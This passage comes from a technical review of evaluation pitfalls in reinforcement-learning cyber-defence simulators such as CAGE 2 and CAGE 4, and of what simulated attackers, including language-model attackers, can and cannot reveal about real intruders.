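The reward tables in the instructions don't include this penalty. The observation described in the instructions also leaves out the signal that an agent is busy, so an agent that relies on this observation has to track time itself. CAGE 2 can't have this problem because every action takes one step.

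KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem because their developers added code that reads the busy signal. When Rice and colleagues switched that code off in H-MARL Expert, it sent about 146 Restores per episode to busy agents. Its average loss rose from 136 to 282 points, which made it look like a much worse defender, even though the actions that ran were identical with and without the code at every step of all 100 test episodes.

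The simulator's log can also record actions that a defender never chose. In a 2025 comparison of KEEP with defenders run by language models, Castro and colleagues counted Sleep among KEEP's actions, although KEEP can't choose Sleep. Rice and colleagues think the counts came from the log. A reader could easily think those entries show KEEP choosing to wait. Castro and colleagues also grouped 499 of a language model's actions by the reasons it gave for them. In one group of 101, the model wrote that it was still installing a decoy but ordered an analysis anyway. The simulator discards any order given to a busy agent, so some of those reasons are probably for actions that never happened.

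### Conclusions that changed when orders waited

Rice and colleagues originally wanted to measure how much a supervisor could help a learned defender. Their supervisor, a simple rule with access to the true state, ordered a Restore on any machine with an intruder, then waited at least 32 steps before giving the same agent another order. The attacker was Wrecker, which focuses on disruption and makes both defenders lose about six times as much as usual.

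For the first month, the rule sent orders without checking whether the agent was busy. The researchers then repeated the test with a rule that acted only when an agent was idle.

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that ran, sent at any time | 60.5% | 35.8% |
| Orders that ran, sent only to idle agents | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Extra loss recovered, sent at any time | 48.7% | 14.0% |
| Extra loss recovered, sent only to idle agents | 67.3% | 58.7% |

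The extra loss is how much more a defender loses against Wrecker than against the standard attacker. The researchers had concluded from the figures of 48.7 and 14.0 percent that the hierarchical design was harder to direct. Most of that gap arose because H-MARL Expert's agents were busy 53 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for KEEP's. When orders went only to idle agents, the gap shrank from 35 percentage points to 9, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The two defenders were also almost equal (74.3 and 73.0 percent) on a measure that compares each with a rule-based defender that sees the true state. A small difference may remain, but there is no longer good evidence that one design is harder to direct.

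The apparent harm from decoys shrank in the same way. Under the supervisor, a hand-written defender that installed decoys lost 244 points more than a similar one that didn't, but only 204 of the about 773 decoy orders it gave per episode ran. When both the supervisor and the defenders waited for agents to be idle, the gap fell to 41 points.

A developer could make the same mistake when testing an alternative action from a saved state. If the agent is busy in that state, CAGE 4 discards the forced action, and the alternative looks worthless even if it would have worked.

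### Faults and turn order in other simulators

Besides the faults with decoys and alerts in CAGE 2, the Alan Turing Institute found that only certain kinds of exploit reliably trigger the defender's penalty, and that some exploits fail on machines where they should work. The researchers think these faults probably influenced defenders' strategies. For example, a defender might learn to ignore an exploit that never triggers the penalty. An attribution method could correctly show that the defender ignores alerts about that exploit, but the developer would need to fix the simulator as well as the policy.

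*Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) reports that the organisers fixed two more bugs in August 2022, a month after the competition's deadline. One had made an exploit fail on two of the user machines. The other had made every machine start an episode looking as if the attacker had already scanned it. The winning entry had achieved its best scores on the faulty version, so Bates and colleagues retrained it before using it as a baseline. Any policy may do worse when its environment changes, so this doesn't prove that the winner exploited either bug. Running the original policy with one fix at a time would show which bug it depended on, if any.

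A simulator can also shape strategy without having a bug. Bates and colleagues trained defenders in Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator in which an attacker spreads along a row of machines. The defenders earned one point for every step that ended with no machine compromised. The researchers varied only which side acted first in each step.

| First to act | Restores per 100 steps | Decoys per 100 steps |
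|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 100 | 0 |
| Defender | 0.6 | 99.4 |
| Varies at random | 59.1 | 40.9 |

Turn order explains why the defenders in the first two rows differ, with one policy favoring recovery and the other deception. Someone who examined one defender from each row might describe both policies correctly but miss that cause.

The top row also shows that a simulator can hide an entire attack. The attacker compromises a machine in about 90 percent of the steps, and the defender restores it before the step ends. The observation and the reward reflect only the state at the end of the step, so the defender gets a perfect score of 100. An audit that compared only these end-of-step states would find no intrusions and classify every Restore as ineffective. To avoid this, Bates and colleagues count the compromised machines both during and at the end of each step and keep the higher number.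 They also recommend testing defenders with a random turn order, since real attackers don't take turns.

### Chance in episodes and training runs

KEEP draws its actions at random from the probabilities its policy gives them. The challenge's evaluation script fixes the random seed for the scenario but not for these draws, so the same defender can score differently in the same scenario. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on each of 100 scenarios. Its scores had a standard deviation of 59.39 points within a scenario and 21.03 points between scenarios. The share of the variance that came from KEEP's own draws and their consequences was therefore

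59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 0.889

or 88.9 percent. A few erratic scenarios contributed a lot to this figure, but it was still 72 percent without the five most variable ones.

Comparing a good episode with a bad one is a risky way to explain a defender, because their scores may differ by chance. A developer might notice that the bad episode had more servers and conclude that the defender can't cope with large networks, when it had randomly sampled a few bad actions. Running both scenarios many times would show whether the difference in scores persists.

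Averages over 100 episodes are noisy too. Two sets of runs with the same KEEP policy differed by as much as 14.9 points, while the top two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard were 4.65 points apart. If those entries vary as much as KEEP does, an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that small would require about 2,900 episodes per entry.

Making the policy always take its most likely action doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the policy a much worse defender. When Rice and colleagues did this to KEEP, its average loss rose from 187 to 552 points. A decision tree that always matched KEEP's most likely action would have perfect fidelity by the usual measure, but it would imitate this weaker defender. A surrogate for a policy like KEEP therefore also has to reproduce the probabilities of its actions.

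Results also vary by chance from one training run to another. Rice and colleagues repaired KEEP's released training code, which had used the same network layout in every episode, then retrained KEEP from scratch three times, changing only the random seed. The three new defenders lost 190, 219 and 317 points on average, a spread of about 127 points. Only one matched the released version. Two were still improving when training stopped, so some of the spread may come from how quickly each one learned.

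An explanation of one of these defenders might be correct and still not apply to the other two. To claim that PPO or a graph-based design leads to a particular strategy, researchers need to train several defenders and find that strategy in most of them.

The choice of checkpoint can also reverse a comparison between two versions. The researchers trained KEEP with and without the code that makes it wait for busy agents, using four random seeds, and tested both versions with that code on. After 100 updates, the version trained without the code was ahead for all four seeds. After 200, it was behind for all four, and it stayed behind until the comparison ended at 400.

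### When is a Restore correct?

Some researchers also report recovery precision, the share of a defender's recovery actions that were correct. For the same Restores by KEEP, Rice and colleagues got two very different figures:

| What counts as correct | Precision |
|---|---|
| The true state shows an intruder on the machine just before the Restore finishes | 45.6% |
| The defender has had an alert about the machine since it last cleaned it | 71.6% |

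The two figures differ partly because simulated users cause false alarms, and an alert counts as evidence until the defender cleans the machine. In a related test with the standard attacker, 38 percent of the machines had an outstanding alert at any given time, but only 28.5 percent of those had an intruder. (The 71.6 percent may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers' reconstruction sometimes counts the defender's own last action as evidence.)

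If a defender often restores clean machines but nearly always has an alert about them, a developer may gain more from improving the alerts than from improving the policy. But an unresolved alert is a weak reason to act, especially if it is old.

Precision also depends on when the simulator records the state. Rice and colleagues first used the state after the Restore had finished. By then the intruder was gone, so every successful Restore looked like a mistake, and KEEP's precision came out at less than 1 percent.

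High precision doesn't guarantee a good score either. When the supervisor gave KEEP's agents orders without any waiting period, 65 percent of the resulting Restores were correct, but the team lost 333 points more than KEEP alone. The supervisor ordered about 402 Restores per episode, but only 74 ran. When it gave orders only to idle agents, exactly the same actions ran, and the score was statistically indistinguishable from KEEP's.

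### What the reward encourages

The unlisted penalty for Restores also changes what a CAGE 4 score means. It accounts for 41 percent of the points KEEP loses against the standard attacker. In the paired tests, H-MARL Expert beat KEEP by 50.9 points, 40.3 of which came from ordering fewer Restores. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the lead mainly to better detection of intruders. These figures don't show why KEEP restores more machines or whether it would do better if it restored fewer.

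A score can also come from code outside the policy. Rice and colleagues note an open bug report about the CAGE 4 evaluation script. The script adds up the rewards that each entry's own code returns instead of taking them from the simulator, so an entry could rewrite its score, though they don't report any that did.

The standard CAGE 2 reward may encourage defenders to protect the wrong machines. The direct benefit of restoring a user machine takes ten steps to offset the penalty for restoring it, compared with one step for an enterprise server. However, the attacker has to go through user machines to reach the servers, so neglecting user machines can lead to greater losses later.

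Bates and colleagues tested the effect of the reward by training 25 PPO defenders with the standard reward and 25 with a simple one. The simple reward gives one point for each step in which no machine is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet. The table shows averages per 100-step episode against B-line.

| | Standard reward | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| Restores on user machines | 16.3 | 62.9 |
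| Restores on enterprise servers | 57.4 | 3.0 |
| Root access gained on enterprise servers | 21.8 | 1.3 |
| Root access gained on the operational server | 8.1 | 0.3 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 |

With the standard reward, the defenders concentrated on enterprise servers and let the attacker get much further into the network. They still prevented nearly all disruption of the operational server, which carries the largest penalty. Bates and colleagues suggest that the best strategy under this reward might be to give up the enterprise servers and keep the attacker there. They consider that strategy untenable in a real network.

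But these defenders lost about 99 points per episode under the standard reward, whereas the leading competition entry lost about 14 over the same number of steps against the same attacker. The simulator versions differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The defenders had probably settled on a strategy that is easy to learn under this reward but scores poorly.

A reward can match the goal and still be hard to learn from. In Yawning Titan's largest network, with 50 machines and the attacker acting first, all 25 defenders trained with the simple reward learned the best possible strategy. None of the 25 trained with a penalty of one point per compromised machine learned it. Because that strategy would have avoided every penalty, the developer would need to change how the agent learns rather than the reward.

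Sometimes the reward leaves out something the defender was meant to protect. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) created this situation on purpose in a version of CAGE 2 by excluding three critical servers (for logins, data and the web front end) from the reward. Against an attacker that targeted those servers, a PPO defender lost 588 points per episode, while one that only monitored the network lost 3,199. Yet both scored 0.61 on the researchers' measure of damage to the critical servers, so by that measure the trained defender protected them no better than monitoring alone.

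An attribution method might show that this defender ignores alerts from the login server. Its training gave it no reason to respond to them, but the result could look like a defect in its neural network.

Mujtaba and colleagues then combined the trained policy with another that favours protecting the critical servers:

π = (1 − α) π_reward + α π_priorities

The parameter α sets the weight of the second policy. With confidentiality as the priority and α fixed at 1, damage fell to 0.27, but the loss rose to 3,648 points, more than with monitoring alone. An adaptive version, which used the second policy only after detecting an attack on a relevant server, reduced damage almost as much, to 0.28, and lost only 970 points.

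The researchers also measured alignment, the share of steps in which the defender chose an action that served the priority. The two versions scored 1.00 and 0.52 but protected the servers almost equally well. A developer should therefore measure the damage itself rather than rely on alignment.

Adding the missing priority to the reward doesn't guarantee that a defender will learn it. With a large bonus for protecting availability, defenders had an alignment score of 0.89 in a network of 16 machines but only 0.06 in one with 46. In the larger network, damage was 0.48, not much better than the 0.59 for a defender trained without the bonus.

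### A debugging procedure

Suppose a CAGE 4 defender leaves an intruder on a server for 20 steps. Before blaming the policy, the developer can check the other possible causes in this order:

1. Compare the policy's orders with the actions that ran. If the policy ordered a Restore while the agent was busy, the simulator discarded it, and the developer should fix the code that sends the orders.
2. Test the simulator on a single action. Load a saved state in which the agent is idle, run a Restore on the server and check that it removes the intruder and costs one point. Check also that the intruder appeared in the defender's observation, because the policy can't respond to something it never received.
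3. Check what the reward favours. From the same saved state, force a Restore in half of the runs and let the policy choose in the other half. If removing the intruder doesn't increase the total reward, the developer should change the reward. This may take many runs: with KEEP's level of randomness, detecting a 10-point difference between two defenders takes about 550 full episodes for each.
4. Rerun the situation with different random seeds for the policy. If the defender restores the server promptly in 95 of 100 reruns, the original episode was probably bad luck.
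5. Test several defenders trained with the same settings but different seeds. If only one of them leaves the intruder alone, the problem may be specific to that training run. If they all do, the training settings or the design of the observation are more likely causes.
6. If the problem remains, examine the policy. Change one part of the observation at a time, such as the server's access alert, and record whether the probability of a Restore changes.

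## What a trained attacker says about real attackers

A security team studies a trained attacker to learn about real intruders who may break into its network. The team trains the attacker in a simulation, uses an explanation method to identify its strategy, and places decoys, monitoring or network barriers to counter that strategy. Goel and colleagues propose using replay priorities to identify the machines and routes that adaptive attackers are likely to target.

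Training attackers is useful because they can find attacks with many steps that people would struggle to list by hand. The team can also repeat a simulated attack as often as it likes, so it can add a firewall rule, run the same attacker a thousand more times and compare the results. Goel and colleagues also suggest training attackers in different styles, such as slow and stealthy or fast and careless, and checking that each behaves as intended.

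Goel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe an intruder's replay priorities during a live attack, so an explanation has to be translated into something visible, such as an unusual login. CyberBattleSim also leaves out simultaneous attackers, attackers that watch for deception, and much of the variety in a company's network. The researchers say these simplifications limit how far the results can be directly extrapolated to real deployments.

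The moving-defence experiment comes closest to testing the proposal. Disabling the attacker's best-performing action hindered the attacker much less than restoring machines at random did. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the random defender acted throughout training, while the defender that disabled the action intervened only twice. Still, knowing the attacker's best-performing action did not lead to an effective barrier.

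### Routes and preferences

Suppose an explanation shows that the attacker finds a password in old code, uses it to open the cloud storage and then reaches a database. That route exists in the simulated network. An engineer can repeat the moves on a test copy of the real network, and if they work, the algorithm that found them and the reward it received no longer matter. But repeating the moves can't show that an intruder would prefer this route over others.

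A trained attacker's preferences depend partly on numbers that the designers choose. Suppose a short route captures a server worth 100 points at the second step. A longer route captures a workstation at each of the first two steps and the server at the fourth. Capturing the server ends the episode. If the discount factor is 0.95 and each workstation is worth w points, the two routes are worth

short route = 0.95 × 100 = 95

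long route = w + 0.95w + 0.95³ × 100 = 1.95w + 85.7

The attacker should take the long route, through the workstations, if each workstation is worth more than about 4.75 points. It does so at 10 points per workstation, and at 1 point it heads for the server. Both routes exist whatever the workstations are worth, so a team that put its only decoy on the attacker's preferred route would be relying on an arbitrary number of points.

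Finding routes doesn't always require learning. In an undefended CyberBattleSim network, an attacker keeps every machine and password it gains, so a short program can start with the first machine, add everything the attacker could reach or learn from there, and repeat until nothing new appears. If removing one machine stops the program from reaching the server, every route in the model passes through that machine. Training ten attackers can't establish this, because all ten may have missed another route. Nyberg and colleagues use a modelling language that can generate a graph of every possible attack step in a model. Learning is more useful when time is short, exploits fail unpredictably or a defender responds.

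If a trained attacker finds no route, that is weak evidence that none exists. Kunz and colleagues trained an attacker alongside a defender that kept breaking a network-availability rule, which ended the episode each time, so the attacker rarely got far enough to learn. It later scored 6 points in a network with no defender, where an attacker trained alone scored 320. A team that tested its network with only the first attacker would have thought the network was almost impossible to break into.

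### Actions and motives

Goel and colleagues' attackers choose among 15 or 18 kinds of action. They can't trick an employee, bribe an administrator or delete a log, because the designers didn't include those actions. A high rank for an action means only that it did better than the other available actions.

The reward also stands in for a real attacker's motive, and small changes to it can produce very different attackers. Kunz and colleagues trained attackers that often chose impossible actions, such as connecting with the wrong password. With a one-point penalty for each impossible action, the attacker stopped making connections altogether and scored zero, while without the penalty it scored 359. An explanation of the first attacker might describe an intruder who avoids moving between machines, even though the penalty caused that behavior.

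*Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) warns that real attackers may have different motives and objectives from simulated ones. For example, the CAGE 4 attackers in *No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) receive as reward whatever the defender loses, mainly by disrupting services and stopping users from working. A spy who wants to copy files unnoticed would avoid those disruptions. To model a spy, the team would need to reward stealing data and penalize being detected, and it should check whether the attacker's route changes when it varies the sizes of the reward and penalty.

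### Opponents that don't respond

Nothing in Goel and colleagues' networks reacts to the attacker, apart from the two simple defenders in the moving-defence experiment. The attacker can make the same noisy mistake hundreds of times without anyone evicting it, so training gives it no reason to be stealthy. Kunz and colleagues trained an attacker without a defender, and its score fell from 320 to 138 when they put a trained defender in the network.

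The attackers in CAGE 2 are scripts that don't learn from the defender they face. Claypoole and colleagues found that 40 to 45 percent of the scripts' attempts to gain root access were on machines where they already had it. When an exploit fails, the script tends to try it again on the same service. A human intruder might become suspicious and try something else, so a decoy that delays the script for ten steps might delay a person for only one.

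CAGE 4 is more realistic in some ways, such as letting defenders block traffic between parts of the network. But its standard attacker is also a script, whose fixed probabilities don't reflect any preference observed in real intruders.

A team that wants to test a barrier should therefore train new attackers with the barrier in place and measure how often they reach the server. Rerunning the old attacker shows only whether the barrier stops an attacker trained without it. The team should train the new attackers with a range of learning algorithms, because Kunz and colleagues' early results suggest that a defender trained against one kind of attacker may do poorly against another.

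### Unfamiliar networks and attackers

*Beyond CAGE* gives some idea of how well a learned strategy carries over to a slightly different network. It tests six trained CAGE 2 defenders on three altered versions of the network without retraining them. The table shows the total points lost by two of the defenders across both active attackers and three episode lengths.

| Network | Second-place competition entry | Tuned PPO defender |
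|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1 | 73.4 |
| Four user machines swapped, with new routes between machines | 166.2 | 95.2 |
| Two enterprise servers swapped | 172.3 | 165.6 |
| Extra routes from user machines to servers | 71.2 | 74.3 |

Swapping two servers tripled the losses of the second-place entry, although the attack routes stayed the same. This is probably because decoys in CAGE 2 work only on particular operating systems, and the defender kept installing the ones it had learned for each position. A team that copies decoy placements from a simulator could make the same mistake if its inventory lists the wrong operating system for a server.

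The defenders also faced a new attacker, RandomMeander, which can attack machines it already controls. This wastes moves, so it does less damage than Meander to a network whose defender does nothing (794 points compared with 972). But five of the six trained defenders lost 11 to 65 percent more to it than to Meander. Unlike Meander, it tries to retake machines it has lost, a behavior the defenders had never encountered. The attacker that does the most damage when the defender does nothing may therefore not be the one that a particular trained defender handles worst.

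These results are about defenders, but attackers trained in one fixed network probably have the same weakness. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) describes their policies as brittle and warns that training with a fixed goal leads to overfitting.

### Moving an attacker between simulators

Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained attackers in Cyberwheel, a simulator that can model large networks, and ran them in two other simulators without retraining. Each simulator has its own observations and actions, so the researchers wrote a translator that turns the policy's choice of target machine into a specific action. One version also uses a neural network trained to make observations from the two simulators hard to tell apart.

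The table shows how often the attackers won in Cyberwheel and in NetSecGame, a fairly similar simulator. An attacker acting at random in NetSecGame won 0.2 percent of the time.

| Version | Cyberwheel | NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| No matching of observations | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Observations matched by hand-written rules | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Hand-written rules and neural network | 60.5% | 45.2% |

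Some of what the attackers learned carried over to the other simulator, but even the best attacker lost more than half of its success rate. Saika and colleagues emphasise that the neural network reduced the gap between the two simulators from 51.7 points to 15.3. The gap shrank because the attacker did worse in Cyberwheel, while its performance in NetSecGame did not improve.

In a CyberBattleSim chain, the attacker with the neural network won all 20 episodes, and the one with only hand-written rules won none. The wins are partly due to the translator. The hard part of the chain is finding the right technique for each machine, and the translator chooses the technique, at one stage by cycling through all the vulnerabilities. The random attacker in this test chose from CyberBattleSim's own actions, without the translator. Giving it the translator would show how much the trained policy contributes.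 A policy that only selects machines can't transfer a preference for particular techniques from one simulator to another.

Shaikh and colleagues trained new attackers for each setting and compared them with language models that had no training in the simulators. In both designs, a planner sets a goal and an executor chooses the actions. The table shows how often, out of 200 episodes, the best attacker of each type disrupted at least one machine.

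| Setting | Reinforcement learning | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4 | 78.5% | 18.0% |
| Cyberwheel, 100 machines | 81.0% | 50.5% |
| Cyberwheel, 1,010 machines | 0% | 55.0% |

The attackers also stalled at different points. In the largest network, the reinforcement-learning attackers gained root access in at most 3.5 percent of episodes, while the best language model did so in 91 percent. In CAGE 4, the same language model gained root access in 96 percent of episodes but went on to disrupt operations in only 15 percent. A team that had studied only one attacker in one simulator could easily have concluded that attackers in general stall where that one did.

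Shaikh and colleagues recommend concentrating defences on the later stages of an attack, because every attacker in the study compromised a machine in every episode. That may only show that the early stages are easy in these simulators. They also suggest that large companies are most exposed to language-model attackers. But they tested only one large network, and size wasn't its only difference from the smaller one, because attackers in the large network couldn't move out of the subnet where they started.

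An attacker's plans may be easy to read but not explain its actions. In one of their checks, they scrambled the planner's goals for a CAGE 4 attacker, and the executor still took exactly the same number of each kind of action.

### From simulators to virtual machines

There is less evidence about how trained attackers behave outside simulators. Kunz and colleagues cite an early CybORG test in which about a third of attempts to move trained agents to a virtual network failed, even though the network had only three machines.

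Saika and colleagues measured how much their transferred attackers' mix of five action types differed from that of an attacker that ran on virtual machines, on a scale where zero means identical. The transferred attackers scored 0.085 and 0.087, compared with 0.111 for an attacker that hadn't been adapted. The improvement is small, and the measure ignores the order and targets of the actions, so an attacker that took the same actions in reverse order would score zero even though it would never get into the network. The researchers leave full results on virtual machines to future work.

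Nyberg and colleagues ran a more informative test on 37 virtual machines. They trained defenders in a simulator, then tested them against two configurations of Lore, an automated attack tool. The guided version took the fastest route to a payroll server, while the exploratory version chose its targets more randomly. The table shows the average combined cost of the attack and the defence, with simulated users present.

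| Defender | Guided attacker | Exploratory attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Hand-written rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Best learned defender | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the guided attacker, doing nothing worked better than any automated defence, because the defenders kept shutting down or isolating machines after false alarms. Against the exploratory attacker, the best learned defender did better than doing nothing, although its performance varied widely between episodes. The human results come from only five people.

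Whether this automated defence was worth using therefore depended on how the attacker chose its targets. A simulated attacker is poor evidence of how real attackers choose theirs, so a team should test its defences against several attackers instead of relying on one forecast.

A study should also run each attacker without a defender. In several rounds of the experiment, the attacker Lore did badly because of a fault, but the researchers thought the defenders were stopping Lore. They discovered the mistake only when they compared these results with Lore's results against a defender that did nothing.

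*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) separates the realism of the virtual network from the realism of the task. Using virtual machines doesn't by itself make the task realistic, because an attacker with the wrong goal will still pursue it when its commands run on real software.

### Language-model attackers

The threat has also changed since researchers designed these simulators. As Shaikh and colleagues explain, language models can use pretrained knowledge to plan and carry out attacks without learning every step in a simulator. They cite research in which teams of language-model agents exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses still unknown to the software's makers. A CyberBattleSim attacker can use only the weaknesses listed by the simulation's designers.

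The language models that Shaikh and colleagues tested also had to choose from the simulators' lists of actions, so the models' failures in CAGE 4 don't show what a language model could do with real attack tools.

A ranking of 15 abstract actions therefore does little to predict how a language-model attacker would behave. But if a small agent can reach a database with a password left in old code, a more capable attacker could use the same password, so the small agent's successes can reveal weaknesses worth fixing. Its failures are even weaker evidence than before that a network is secure.

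The small agent's speed is harder to interpret. Kunz and colleagues' attackers practised for 300,000 steps in the network where the researchers tested them. A real intruder would rarely get such practice, but may have techniques that the simulator leaves out. The number of steps in a simulated attack therefore doesn't predict how long a real one would take.

### Claims for a threat model

A security team can use the following claims from a trained attacker in its threat model:

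- **A route exists.** The attacker's log proves this for the simulated network. Before making the claim about the real network, the team should repeat the moves on an accurate test copy.
- **A machine lies on every route.** This requires a search of all the routes in the model, because a trained attacker may have missed some. It holds for the real network only if the model includes every relevant connection and weakness.
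- **A barrier makes the simulated attack harder.** The team should retrain attackers with the barrier in place, using several algorithms and rewards, and report how much their success rate falls. It should also measure how much the barrier disrupts ordinary users.
- **An attacker with certain actions, starting access and rewards favours a route.** The team should state those conditions and treat the preference as a scenario to test. To claim that real intruders favour the route, it would need evidence from real intrusions.
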